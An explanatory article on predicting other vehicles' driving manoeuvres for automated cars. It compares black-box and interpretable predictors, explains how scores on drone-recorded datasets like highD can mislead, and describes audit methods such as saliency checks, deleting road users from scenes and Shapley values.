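# Interpretable and black-box models for predicting driving manoeuvres, and what transparency contributes to autonomous vehicle safety

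## What a manoeuvre predictor does and why its transparency is disputed

An automated car has no direct way to learn what other drivers intend, so it uses a model called a manoeuvre predictor to estimate it. The predictor uses a nearby vehicle's recent movements to give a probability for each discrete action that vehicle might take next: keep lane, change lane left or right, turn, or stop. Engineers call the nearby vehicle the target vehicle and the automated car the ego vehicle. The most accurate predictors are usually deep neural networks, whose computations nobody can follow by reading them. Some researchers argue that such black-box models should not be used in safety-critical work where a readable model could do the job. Others reply that people can judge a car's safety by how it drives, even if nobody can read its software.

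An autonomous car, the ego vehicle, is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the lane beside a joining slip road. On the slip road, 32 metres ahead, a target vehicle is travelling at 22 metres per second, and its lane is about to end. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed the perception software, which turns their readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and headings. From the last few seconds of that list, the predictor might return a 70% chance that the target merges in front of the ego vehicle, 25% that it waits and merges behind, and 5% that it stops at the end of the slip road. The planner uses these probabilities to compare several possible paths for the ego vehicle and picks one, and the control software turns that path into steering and braking. The cycle then repeats. According to Amazon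 Science, the software in the robotaxi of Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, forecasts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second.

Suppose the target does merge in front of the ego vehicle, which is gaining on it by 8 metres per second. The ego vehicle has to lose that speed within the gap, which takes a steady deceleration of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. At 32 metres that is 1 metre per second squared, hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. If the predictor keeps the merge at a low probability for three more seconds, the gap shrinks to 8 metres and the car has to brake hard, at 4 metres per second squared. Half a second later it needs 8 metres per second squared, close to what tyres can deliver on dry tarmac. Wrongly predicting a merge is also dangerous, because a car that brakes unnecessarily on a motorway endangers whoever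 is behind it. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists unsafe braking, uncomfortable control and too little time for vehicles to cooperate as consequences of a late or wrong forecast.

Systems that forecast the target's future positions instead of naming its action are usually called trajectory predictors. They often work with manoeuvre predictors, because the path is much easier to predict once a model has determined which exit the driver is heading for.

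A separate body of research also uses the word "manoeuvre", but for what the ego vehicle's own driver is about to do. Its models typically use a cabin camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes, so that the car can give a warning before the driver pulls into an occupied lane. The ego vehicle has no such view of the driver of the target vehicle on the slip road, and can observe only that vehicle's bodywork, indicators and motion. A buyer therefore cannot use accuracy figures from one task to judge a model built for the other.

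### How the black boxes work

Early lane-change models were hand-written rules. A gap-acceptance model, for example, assumes that a driver changes lane once the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind exceed certain thresholds. Anyone can read such a rule, but Manzour and colleagues note in their review that it handles complicated interactions poorly. Researchers then turned to models that learn from recorded traffic, such as hidden Markov models. These treat the driver's intention as an unseen state that changes from moment to moment with learned probabilities, and infer it from the visible motion. Researchers were using LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for lane-change prediction by 2018, and transformers, the architecture behind large language models, by 2023.

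An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the target's history one time step at a time and carries a memory forward in the form of a list of numbers. Each step supplies fresh measurements, such as speed, distance from the lane markings and gap to the car ahead. The network then does four things:

1. From the new measurements and its own previous output it computes three sets of "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1.
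2. It multiplies every entry in the memory by a forget gate. A gate near 0 wipes the entry, and a gate near 1 keeps it.
3. It computes a candidate value for every entry, multiplies that by an input gate and adds the result to the memory.
4. It rescales the memory, multiplies it by an output gate and passes the result on to the next step.

The network updates each memory entry as follows: new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate. If an entry stands at 0.5, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.6, it becomes 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93. After the last time step, a final layer converts the output into a probability for each manoeuvre. The arithmetic is ordinary, but it is hard to follow because there is so much of it and none of it is labelled. One layer with ten inputs and 128 memory entries has about 71,000 learned weights. Training adjusts these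 weights to lower the error, without tying any particular entry to a meaning such as "drifting towards the line".

A transformer represents each vehicle at each time step as a list of numbers called a token. Three seconds of history at ten readings a second, for the target and six neighbours, makes 210 tokens. The network computes three more lists from each token, called the query, key and value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with all 210 keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend the 210 values into the update. In the merging scene, the update to the target's latest position might draw heavily on the ego vehicle's approach speed two seconds earlier and hardly at all on a lorry three lanes away. A transformer has no running memory, so it takes that earlier speed directly from its token, whereas an LSTM would have to carry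 the information through a long chain of memory updates.

Real models run several of these comparisons in parallel and stack them in layers. A single comparison in the example produces 210 × 210 = 44,100 weights, which engineers can print out. A large weight shows where information came from but not what the later layers did with it, so it doesn't by itself explain the prediction.

### Which cars still have a separate predictor

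In the motorway scene, the predictor was separate software whose output engineers could inspect. Some systems now use a network that goes from raw sensor input to a motion plan, an approach Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) survey in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. Its appeal is that training can tune perception and planning together, whereas a conventional system tunes each stage for its own task.

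Tesla has gone furthest in this direction. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of its AI team, said that the company had replaced separate perception, prediction and planning software with one network, which takes in camera video, navigation instructions, the car's own motion and audio, and outputs the next driving action. The main argument was that the interfaces between modules lose information. Elluswamy's example was a flock of birds beside the road, whose leg movements indicate whether they will cross. A modular system would need a dedicated detector for the birds' legs and a separate predictor for the birds' behaviour.

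Such a car still forecasts how other vehicles will move. In another of Elluswamy's clips, the Tesla brakes well before a vehicle ahead skids into a barrier. The explanation given is that the other vehicle was rotating faster than a lane change requires. That may well be right, but the clip shows only the Tesla's planned speed, so it cannot confirm the reason. Elluswamy adds that engineers can attach probes to the network to read its geometric reasoning, including how it expects other vehicles to move, though the car need not produce any of this while it drives.

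Wayve, a British company, also trains one large network for the whole driving task. Wayve and Tesla both now carry members of the public. Uber (2026) announced supervised Wayve rides in London on 2 September, and The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that Tesla has a few driverless Cybercabs carrying paying customers in Austin.

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless service in the United States, uses an intermediate design. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a component called the World Decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectories. Error signals flow through the whole model during training, as in an end-to-end system, but the model still produces explicit objects and road features that engineers can check. *ML at Waymo* (2026), a slide deck by Tsui, the head of Waymo's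 machine-learning platform, also lists "agent predictions" as an output next to "driving actions". Waymo's predictions can therefore be scored against what other road users then did. It is unclear from the company's account whether the chosen trajectory depends on those predictions or on richer internal signals that both outputs share.

Zoox appears closer to the older layout. ResumeGeni's *Software Engineer* (2026), a copy of a Zoox job advertisement from June, describes a Prediction & Behavior team that works closely with a separate Planner team. Team structure is weak evidence about software, but it fits the company's earlier description. NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers, keeps both designs in one vehicle. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan, a classical stack and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration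 layer chooses between them.

The label "end-to-end" indicates less about a driving system's structure than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that the term describes a way of training, and that a network with separate modules can still be trained end to end. The article also notes that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". To judge a predictor, it is more useful to ask the supplier whether the system outputs an explicit forecast for each target vehicle and whether the planner has to use it.

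### Interpretable, explained afterwards, or proved

Suppliers use "explainable" for at least three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

An interpretable model is one whose own computation people can read and check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the standard argument for such models, describes them as constrained in form. They might use few variables, for example, or have an output that may only rise as a given input rises. There is no all-purpose definition, and the paper places models on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained. A decision tree with half a dozen questions, starting with whether the target is in the correct lane for an exit and then at what angle it sits in that lane, is near the transparent end.

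A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain a black box's output. The common methods, according to *Glass-Box Automated Driving* by Bellone, Sell and Soe, are saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, and SHAP and LIME, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. They are easy to adopt because the model doesn't have to change. But the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it names something other than what determined the output. This can easily happen with driving data because many of the variables are correlated. Time-to-collision, for example, is the gap divided by the closing speed. An explanation based on short time-to-collision can match a network's forecasts almost perfectly even though the network relies on closing speed, but it will stop matching them in traffic where the gap is unusual.

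Formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every possible input. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, did this for a predictor that works out which exit a vehicle is heading for. They translated its decision trees into logic and used an automated solver to search for inputs that broke a property, for example that the predictor always gives a vehicle in the correct lane for an exit at least a certain probability of taking it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property is proved. If it finds one, engineers can study that failure. The proof covers only that property, so a verified predictor can still be wrong about most drivers. A readable method may also be infeasible to verify. One that Brewitt and colleagues compared with GRIT computes the best plan for each possible goal and checks which plan the driver seems to be following. People find its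 reasoning easy to follow, but the planning takes too much computation for verification to be feasible.

### The claim in four links

The case for transparent predictors tends to arrive as a single claim, that readable models make cars safer. It is really a chain, and each link needs its own evidence:

1. Deep predictors are hard to audit, an audit being a check by someone other than the builder of what the model relies on and where it fails. One could test this by planting faults in a network and counting how many the auditors find.
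2. Interpretable predictors are easier to audit. The same auditors would have to find more of the same faults, or find them faster, in a readable model of similar accuracy.
3. Auditing finds errors that testing misses. This needs a fault that got through a serious test programme and that an audit then exposed.
4. Fixing those errors prevents crashes. Here the evidence would have to come from cars on the road, or from simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, before and after the repair.

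A sceptic can accept the first two and still see no safety benefit, if ordinary testing would have caught the same faults anyway.

Rudin argues mainly for the first two. An explanation of a black box, the argument runs, must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could simply replace it. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which tenth. It can also reach the right answer by the wrong route. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Yet it is possible, Rudin points out, that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.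 And when something goes wrong, engineers who added an explainer now have two models to debug. (Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, a question of measurement that the choice of data can tip either way.)

These are good reasons to distrust post-hoc explanations, but they come from courts, hospitals and power grids, and how well they apply to driving depends on the predictor's inputs. Rudin is most confident about structured data with meaningful features. Speeds, gaps and lane positions from the perception software fit that description well, but eight camera feeds do not, so the move to end-to-end driving removes the stage where an interpretable model would be easiest to use. For a similar reason, Bellone and colleagues judge a fully interpretable car impractical and propose interpretable logic for decisions such as lane changes, with deep networks for perception.

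Audits can catch faults that tests miss, as a study from the robotaxi developer Motional and MIT shows. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the last stage of an experimental planner so that its choices had to pass through named concepts such as "close to cyclist". They then drove the car towards a cyclist on a closed site. It stopped safely every time, which an ordinary test would have recorded as a pass, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1% throughout. The team investigated and found that a rule-based backup had stopped the car. The planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the rider.

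This is close to what the claim needs, with two reservations. The concept readings were rough, with an average precision of 23% across concepts, so a low reading alone could have been a measurement error, and the follow-up analysis was needed to show that the planner was at fault. Simulating the planner without its backup would probably also have exposed the flaw. The case does show that a safety layer can hide a fault from tests of the whole car. This matters for Waymo, whose answer to opacity is such a layer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that "you can't build trust with a black box", and the remedy it describes is an independent system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. That system, which is itself partly AI, makes the car's behaviour safer but doesn't make the forecast behind it easier to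 interpret.

The opposing view is that performance is the evidence that matters. Elluswamy says engineers can inspect Tesla's network by attaching probes that display, for instance, the three-dimensional scene it has reconstructed. But he bases his argument for its safety on mileage and simulation. He cites at least twice the distance between collisions with the self-driving software as with manual driving, and replays that test a new version of the network on an old mistake. The mileage comparison somewhat overstates the software's safety, because a human supervises it in customers' cars. Waymo's record does not have that weakness, because its cars had no driver. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, across 220 million driverless miles. No audit of a predictor has produced comparable evidence, and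 a regulator who had to choose between an audit and the crash record would be right to choose the crash record.

Still, a crash record measures the safety of the whole car, including its sensors, maps and backup, so it reveals little about the predictor. It also takes a long time to build up. Brewitt and colleagues put the driving needed to validate an automated vehicle by mileage alone in the billions of miles, and Waymo (2026), far ahead of its American rivals, had reached 270 million by the end of June. Serious injuries are common enough for a fleet of that size to measure, but rarer failures, such as a particular kind of merge that the predictor always misreads, may not show up in the totals for years. A newcomer has no such record. Zoox could not build up supervised miles in its vehicle before launch because the vehicle has no steering wheel for a test driver to hold. Zoox's head of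 system design told Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that the company had to rely on analysis, simulation and data instead.

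## Defining the prediction task and scoring it fairly

Developers without years of driverless mileage have to judge their predictors largely on recorded traffic, as does anyone comparing predictors from published papers. Published scores are often above 90%, but they don't all measure the same thing. A model that scores 96% may forecast lane changes several seconds ahead, or it may detect them after they have begun. Lane changes may also be more than fifty times as common in its test set as on a real road.

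### The drone recordings

Much of the research uses a family of datasets that drones recorded over German roads. One of these, highD, covers motorways. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018, *The highD Dataset*) hovered a drone beside the road at six sites around Cologne and filmed about 420 metres of motorway at a time, at 25 frames a second. Software found the vehicles in each frame and joined the detections into tracks. The 16.5 hours of film show 110,000 vehicles and more than 11,000 lane changes, about half of them from start to finish.

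*The inD Dataset* (2019) covers four German intersections, with ten hours of recordings and more than 11,500 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. rounD covers three German roundabouts, where the natural task is to predict which exit a driver will take. The review *Car-Following Models* (2023) gives rounD's size as six hours of recordings and more than 13,746 road users.

Drivers don't notice the drone, and from above no vehicle blocks the view of another. In highD the average position error is below 3 centimetres. A predictor in a moving car gets much worse data, because its sensors lose vehicles behind lorries and become less accurate with distance. The highD team also flew only in good conditions, on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) adds that highD contains mainly faster traffic, so it is a poor test of prediction in traffic jams. The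 recorded variables don't include indicator lights, so a team using highD cannot find out how much indicators would improve prediction.

The tracks may also give models information that a car on the road could not have measured. Krajewski and colleagues smoothed each track using all the detections of that vehicle, including later ones, so the sideways speed recorded at a given moment may partly reflect movement that came just afterwards. It is unclear how much this raises published scores. It would be safer to filter the tracks again using only past frames, at least before relying on small differences near the start of a manoeuvre.

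### Classes, inputs and horizon

On a motorway, the usual classes are keep lane, change left and change right. The direction of a lane change is often easy to predict. Abouras and Elias (2026), in *From Observation to Prediction*, trained one LSTM on highD to detect a coming lane change and a second to predict its direction. The second was right 99.5% of the time four seconds ahead. highD's motorways have two or three lanes each way, and where there are two, a car can change lane in only one direction, so its current lane determines the direction.

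These three classes would not have been enough in the slip-road scene. The ego vehicle had to predict whether the target would merge in front of it or behind it, and both count as the same lane change.

Studies differ more in their inputs than in the classes they predict. In *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) gave their networks 36 numbers per frame: the target vehicle's position and speed, each measured along and across the road, and the same four values for up to eight surrounding vehicles. They tried one, two and three seconds of history, and the longer histories brought no consistent benefit. Abouras and Elias used a fifth of a second of history.

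The prediction horizon can mean two things. In a test with a fixed prediction time, every window of data ends at the same time before the manoeuvre, say two seconds. In an interval test, the model predicts whether a lane change will happen within the next few seconds. De Cristofaro and colleagues prefer the interval because a network trained at one fixed time before a lane change may miss the same lane change slightly earlier or later. The interval task is also more realistic, since a car on the road has to keep predicting without knowing when a manoeuvre is due.

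But an interval score averages easy cases with hard ones. The best transformer accuracy in their tests fell from about 97% with a three-second limit to about 85% with a six-second limit. A model that predicts 97% of the lane changes due within three seconds can average 85% over six seconds while predicting only 73% of those due in the later three, which would give a planner the most time. Scoring each second separately, as Manzour and colleagues do, shows this decline.

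The limit also determines what counts as keeping lane. A driver who changes lane five seconds from now counts as keeping lane in the three-second test and as changing lane in the six-second one. If the model predicts the change, the three-second test scores the prediction as a mistake, although the warning might have been useful to the planner.

Longer horizons also change the mix of vehicles. A car at 120 km/h crosses highD's 420-metre road section in under 13 seconds, while a lorry at 80 km/h takes 19. De Cristofaro and colleagues needed the full history and horizon in view before each lane change. They had 9,517 usable lane changes with one second of history and a three-second horizon, but only 3,835 with three seconds of history and a six-second horizon. The remaining vehicles are probably slower on average, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the different mix of vehicles.

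The stated prediction horizon also has to cover the time the computer needs to make the prediction. Abouras and Elias's network took about a second, and they acknowledge that this makes their one-second version obsolete.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

At 25 frames a second, two consecutive windows from the same vehicle are almost identical. If a random split puts one in the training data and the other in the test data, a model can score well by memorising the vehicle. Splitting by vehicle keeps these windows in the same set, but each vehicle also appears in its neighbours' inputs, so it is safer to put each recording entirely in one set.

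Manzour and colleagues did this, with 75% of the data for training and 25% for testing. De Cristofaro and colleagues divided individual windows instead. They limited duplication by taking at most one lane-keeping window from each vehicle, but the same stretch of traffic could still appear in both the training and test data. Abouras and Elias give only the proportions, 80 to 20. They also report that the target vehicle's own coordinates were among the strongest influences on their model's output. That may be harmless, because a vehicle's position across the road shows which lane it is in. But the same result would be expected from a model that had memorised vehicles or sites, so a buyer should ask for a new score with no recording used in both training and testing.

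highD has 60 recordings from only six sites, so a model tested on held-out recordings will usually have trained on other recordings from the same site. Holding out an entire site would be a stricter test.

The number of test samples can also mislead. Manzour and colleagues tested on 50,000 frames per class, but five seconds of video contain 125 frames, so those 50,000 could come from only 400 lane changes.

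### What the scores mean on a real road

Recall is the share of real lane changes that a model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm for every car. Each class has its own F1, and macro F1 is the plain average across classes, which gives a rare manoeuvre the same weight as a common one. In one of the six-second tests by De Cristofaro and colleagues, a transformer had an F1 of 86.2% for keeping lane, 86.1% for changing left and 82.3% for changing right, giving a macro F1 of 84.9%.

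Precision depends on how common lane changes are, and on motorways they are rare. In the highD data that Abouras and Elias prepared for one-second-ahead prediction, about 330,000 windows (0.9%) led to a lane change and 36 million did not. They then balanced the classes for both training and testing, as did the other two teams, in slightly different proportions. Balancing helps a network learn the rare classes, but a model tested on balanced data produces far fewer false alarms than it would on a road.

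As an illustration, take 10,000 windows in which 100 hold a lane change, and a model with 96% recall that raises a false alarm in 4% of the remaining windows. It catches 96 lane changes. It also raises 396 false alarms, because 4% of 9,900 is 396. Only 96 of its 492 alarms are right, or about 20%. The same model looks very different on a balanced test:

| Measure | Half the windows hold a lane change | 1 window in 100 does |
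|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 96% | 20% |
| F1 for lane changes | 96% | 32% |
| Macro F1, two classes | 96% | 65% |

Accuracy doesn't help here, because a model that always predicted "keep lane" would reach 99% on the realistic set without catching any lane changes. For 80% of its alarms to be right at the same recall, the model in the example could raise only 24 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.24%.

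The vehicles in highD drove for a total of 447 hours, so a 4% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 18 hours of false alarms. These would tend to come in runs, because one car drifting towards the line can set off alarms in many consecutive windows. So the number of false alarms per hour of driving, with each run counted once, is more useful to a buyer than a count of windows.

A planner that weighs several possible paths needs calibrated probabilities, not just alarms. When a well-calibrated predictor gives a 70% chance of a lane change, one follows about 70% of the time. Engineers check calibration by sorting the forecasts into probability bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the manoeuvre followed.

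Training on balanced classes distorts a model's calibration. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of lane changes and lane keeping gives a 70% chance of a lane change, or odds of 2.33 to 1. On a road where the base rate is 1 in 100, correcting for it means dividing those odds by 99, which gives a probability of about 2.3%. The correction is easy when the base rate is known, but the rate varies widely by location. At the end of a slip road, for example, almost everyone changes lane. Manzour and colleagues publish probabilities for individual cases, such as 84% for a right lane change four seconds ahead, but no measure of calibration. Without one, there is no good reason for a planner to treat that 84% as a real frequency.

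### When the manoeuvre begins

Every prediction horizon is measured back from a moment called time zero. The choice of that moment matters more than the other choices because it determines whether the model learns to recognise a lane change or to anticipate one. Arithmetic can largely correct a score for the effect of balanced classes, but it cannot convert a recognition score into an anticipation score.

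De Cristofaro and colleagues put time zero at the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the lane line, while Manzour and colleagues put it at the moment the vehicle reaches the marking. For a car 1.8 metres wide moving sideways at 1 metre per second, these moments are 0.9 seconds apart. A forecast made "one second ahead" under the first definition therefore comes at about the time the wheels touch the line.

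A car changing lanes moves sideways for a while before it reaches the lane marking. From the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide, it has just under a metre to go. If it accelerates sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, that takes about two seconds, during which the manoeuvre is already visible in the data as sideways speed.

Manzour and colleagues measured what happens without this help. Their model learns a graph of how named driving variables affect one another and the manoeuvre. They first trained and scored it on the seconds before the car reached the marking. Then they moved time zero back to just before sideways motion began and trained it again, once with all its inputs and once without sideways speed and sideways acceleration. The macro F1 scores were:

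| Seconds before time zero | Time zero: car reaches marking | Time zero: sideways motion begins | The same, without sideways inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 96.3% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 96.0% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 95.4% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 3 to 4 | 89.3% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 80.9% | 78.0% | 76.9% |

In the last second before time zero, the score is almost 18 points lower when the car has not yet started to move sideways. In that case, removing the sideways inputs lowers the score by only 0.4 points, and a second earlier the model does slightly better without them. This makes sense, because those inputs contain almost no information before the car moves sideways. In the first set-up, the score falls to 80.9% by the fifth second before time zero, close to the level before sideways motion, presumably because most of the cars were still driving straight then.

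Most of the difference between the 96% and 78% scores therefore comes from recognising a manoeuvre already under way. A score of 78% is still well above the 33% or so expected from random guessing among three balanced classes. A slow vehicle ahead and a free lane alongside indicate what a driver is likely to do, even several seconds in advance. The score is still 71.6% between seven and eight seconds before the movement starts.

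On a real road, though, 78% accuracy would be too low to justify much action. If the errors were spread evenly across the classes, about 22% of lane-keeping windows would produce a false alarm. With one lane change in every 100 windows, only about 3 or 4 alarms in 100 would be correct. A planner could use such a forecast to leave a little more room, but the forecast would hardly justify braking.

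Recognition is still useful, because even a second or two of extra warning would have let the ego vehicle brake more gently in the slip-road scene. But a supplier that advertises early anticipation should report the score for predictions made before the sideways motion begins. It should also explain how it identified that starting point, because cars always drift a little within their lane.

Roundabouts raise a similar problem, since a car's heading reveals its exit in the last few metres. *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts* (2021), which uses rounD, leaves out any part of a track more than a vehicle's length from the roundabout, so its results cannot show how well a model would predict the exit from further back on the approach.

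### Other roads and other countries

Scores also depend on the kind of road. Abouras and Elias's LSTM was 94.6% accurate four seconds ahead on highD, which covers plain motorway. The same design, trained and tested on exiD, a related drone dataset from German motorway entrances and exits, was 76.9% accurate. The slip-road scene is closer to exiD, so the highD figure is of little use to a buyer who cares about merging.

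A model can be even less accurate on traffic from another country. In 2025, researchers trained transformers on exiD and on motorway recordings from Hong Kong. Their main results were 85.44% accuracy when the training and test traffic came from the same dataset and 71.94% when it came from different ones. Training on both datasets raised accuracy to 86.84%.

The detailed results are much worse than the headline result and hard to reconcile with it. The model trained in Germany was right in only 44.56% of the Hong Kong cases, and the model trained in Hong Kong in 39.43% of the German ones. The researchers suspected that differences in speed were the cause, so they repeated the test with vehicles averaging between 20 and 30 metres per second. Accuracy fell to 41.30% and 23.37%, respectively. Lane keeping made up half of that smaller dataset, so always predicting "keep lane" would have scored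 about 50%.

A score of 23% is worse than random guessing among three classes, which suggests that the model had learned a pattern that was reversed in the test data. One plausible cause is that Hong Kong drives on the left and Germany on the right, so drivers pull out to overtake in opposite directions. Unless a team mirrors one of the datasets, a model that has learned the overtaking side from one will predict the wrong side in the other. Lane changes in slow traffic also differed, with most going left in Hong Kong and most going right in Germany.

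Joint training fixed most of this problem. The combined model reached 86.71% on German traffic and 77.95% on Hong Kong traffic, about as good as models trained separately for each place. A predictor trained on both can therefore work in both places, but a good score in one is no evidence that it will work in the other.

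## Auditing a black-box predictor

The German and Hong Kong predictors failed on each other's traffic, and the accuracy figures did not show why. An auditor looks for the reason by working out what the model relies on. Reading the weights does not reveal this, though it is the obvious method.

### Why reading the weights fails

An LSTM computes each of its three gates and its candidate from a weighted sum of the new measurements and the layer's own previous outputs, plus a constant. It does this for every memory entry, so a layer with h memory entries and d inputs has this many learned numbers:

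4h(h + d + 1)

A small layer with 64 entries and five inputs has 4 × 64 × 70 = 17,920 learned numbers. The inputs might be the target's speed, its sideways speed, its distance from the lane marking, and the gaps ahead and behind.

An engineer could inspect all 17,920 of the layer's parameters in about 50 hours, at ten seconds each, but most would be hard to interpret. Only 1,280 of them multiply a named measurement. Another 16,384 multiply the layer's previous outputs, which are mixtures of everything the layer computed a step earlier, and the remaining 256 are constants. The numbering of the layer's output entries is also arbitrary. Swapping entries 12 and 40, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a second training run need not put the same information in the same place.

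Predictors for city traffic are far larger. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested three trajectory predictors with 15, 42 and 125 million weights. The largest, MultiPath++, is based on an LSTM.

### Attention weights and heatmaps

A transformer's attention weights are easy to print but a poor guide to what a forecast depended on. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which attention weights often failed to match other measures of an input's importance.

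Saliency maps can give a low score to the input that decided a prediction. Most score each input by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if that input changed very slightly. On a camera image, the scores form a heatmap. Suppose a network gives a merge a probability of 99.9% because the target's lane is about to end. A slight change in the distance to the end of the lane hardly changes the output, so the distance scores close to zero. A common remedy, called integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, but someone has to choose the baseline. For images it is often a black picture. The equivalent for a motorway track would be a speed of zero, which is not neutral because stopping on a motorway is an emergency.

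Jost and colleagues also cite work in which many saliency methods acted as simple edge detectors, producing much the same heatmap whatever the network had learned. An auditor can check for this by replacing the learned weights with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it provides no useful evidence about the model.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) add that a heatmap cannot properly show a feature that has no location, such as the weather, or one that comes from the car's own speed. In one of the two driving networks they studied, the image-processing layers tended to push high scores towards the centre of the picture, where these scores could hide the real signal.

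A better check is to delete the pixels that the map marks as important and measure how fast accuracy falls. A steep fall means that the classifier relied on those pixels. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran this test on traffic-sign classifiers, removing the highest-ranked pixels step by step and filling the holes with plausible values. Maps were more faithful for networks that the team had pruned by removing the less important weights. The quality of an explanation therefore depends on how the supplier trained the network as well as on the explanation method, so a buyer would have to repeat the test on the model being sold.

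### Removing vehicles from the scene

Tracked vehicles are much easier to delete from a model's input than pixels are. The auditor marks a vehicle's data as missing and runs the model again. Roelofs and colleagues, at Google and Waymo, turned this into a benchmark called CausalAgents.

To find out which road users should matter, the researchers had five people watch each 20-second recording from a Waymo car and mark every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced how the car drove. They counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted all the others and had each model forecast the Waymo car's path again. They measured the path error, the average distance between the real path and the closest of the model's six predicted paths.

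If the deleted road users were irrelevant, removing them should not have changed the forecasts. Yet the path error of MultiPath++ changed by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, counting increases and decreases alike, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the models, this figure ranged from 25% to 38%. The average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres because its forecast improved in 43% of the scenes, so gains and losses largely cancelled out. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres.

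Part of this may be an effect of the test, because deleting nearly nine-tenths of the road users leaves the street much emptier than was usual in the training data. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. The labels also depend on judgement. Of the road users labelled relevant, 24% had only one labeller's vote, and in a queue of five cars the labellers were expected to mark only the nearest.

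A vehicle can also give a predictor useful information without influencing other road users. Parked cars, for example, show where the road runs. After the deletions, some forecasts no longer followed the road layout, even though the models also had a map. A predictor that uses parked cars this way will usually be right but will be least reliable in an empty street.

As a partial remedy for what the audit found, the team retrained one version of MultiPath++ while randomly deleting stationary road users from its training scenes. Its average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its ordinary path error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

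### Shapley values

Deleting one vehicle at a time can miss things. In an example from Roelofs and colleagues, two pedestrians block the car's path. Deleting either of them changes nothing, because the other is still in the way, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing each neighbour in every possible combination with the others. The Shapley value of neighbour i is

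φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of neighbours, S is any group of them that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's error when it receives only S. The second bracket is the change in error when i joins S. The first bracket weights this change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the neighbours could be added.

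Suppose the target on the slip road has two neighbours, A and B. The model's error is 1.10 metres with neither, 0.90 with A alone, 1.20 with B alone and 1.05 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20 | 1.05 − 0.90 = +0.15 |
| B, then A | 1.05 − 1.20 = −0.15 | 1.20 − 1.10 = +0.10 |
| Average | −0.175 | +0.125 |

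A improves the forecast and B makes it worse. The two values add up to −0.05, the total change from 1.10 to 1.05. An auditor who compared only "all neighbours" with "no neighbours" would conclude that neighbours help slightly and miss the harm done by B.

The number of groups doubles with each extra neighbour, and 20 neighbours give more than a million. Auditors therefore sample random orders of the neighbours instead of trying every group. They also need to know what the target did, because v is an error. The method therefore works on recordings and not in a moving car. For a manoeuvre predictor, v could be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the manoeuvre that followed.

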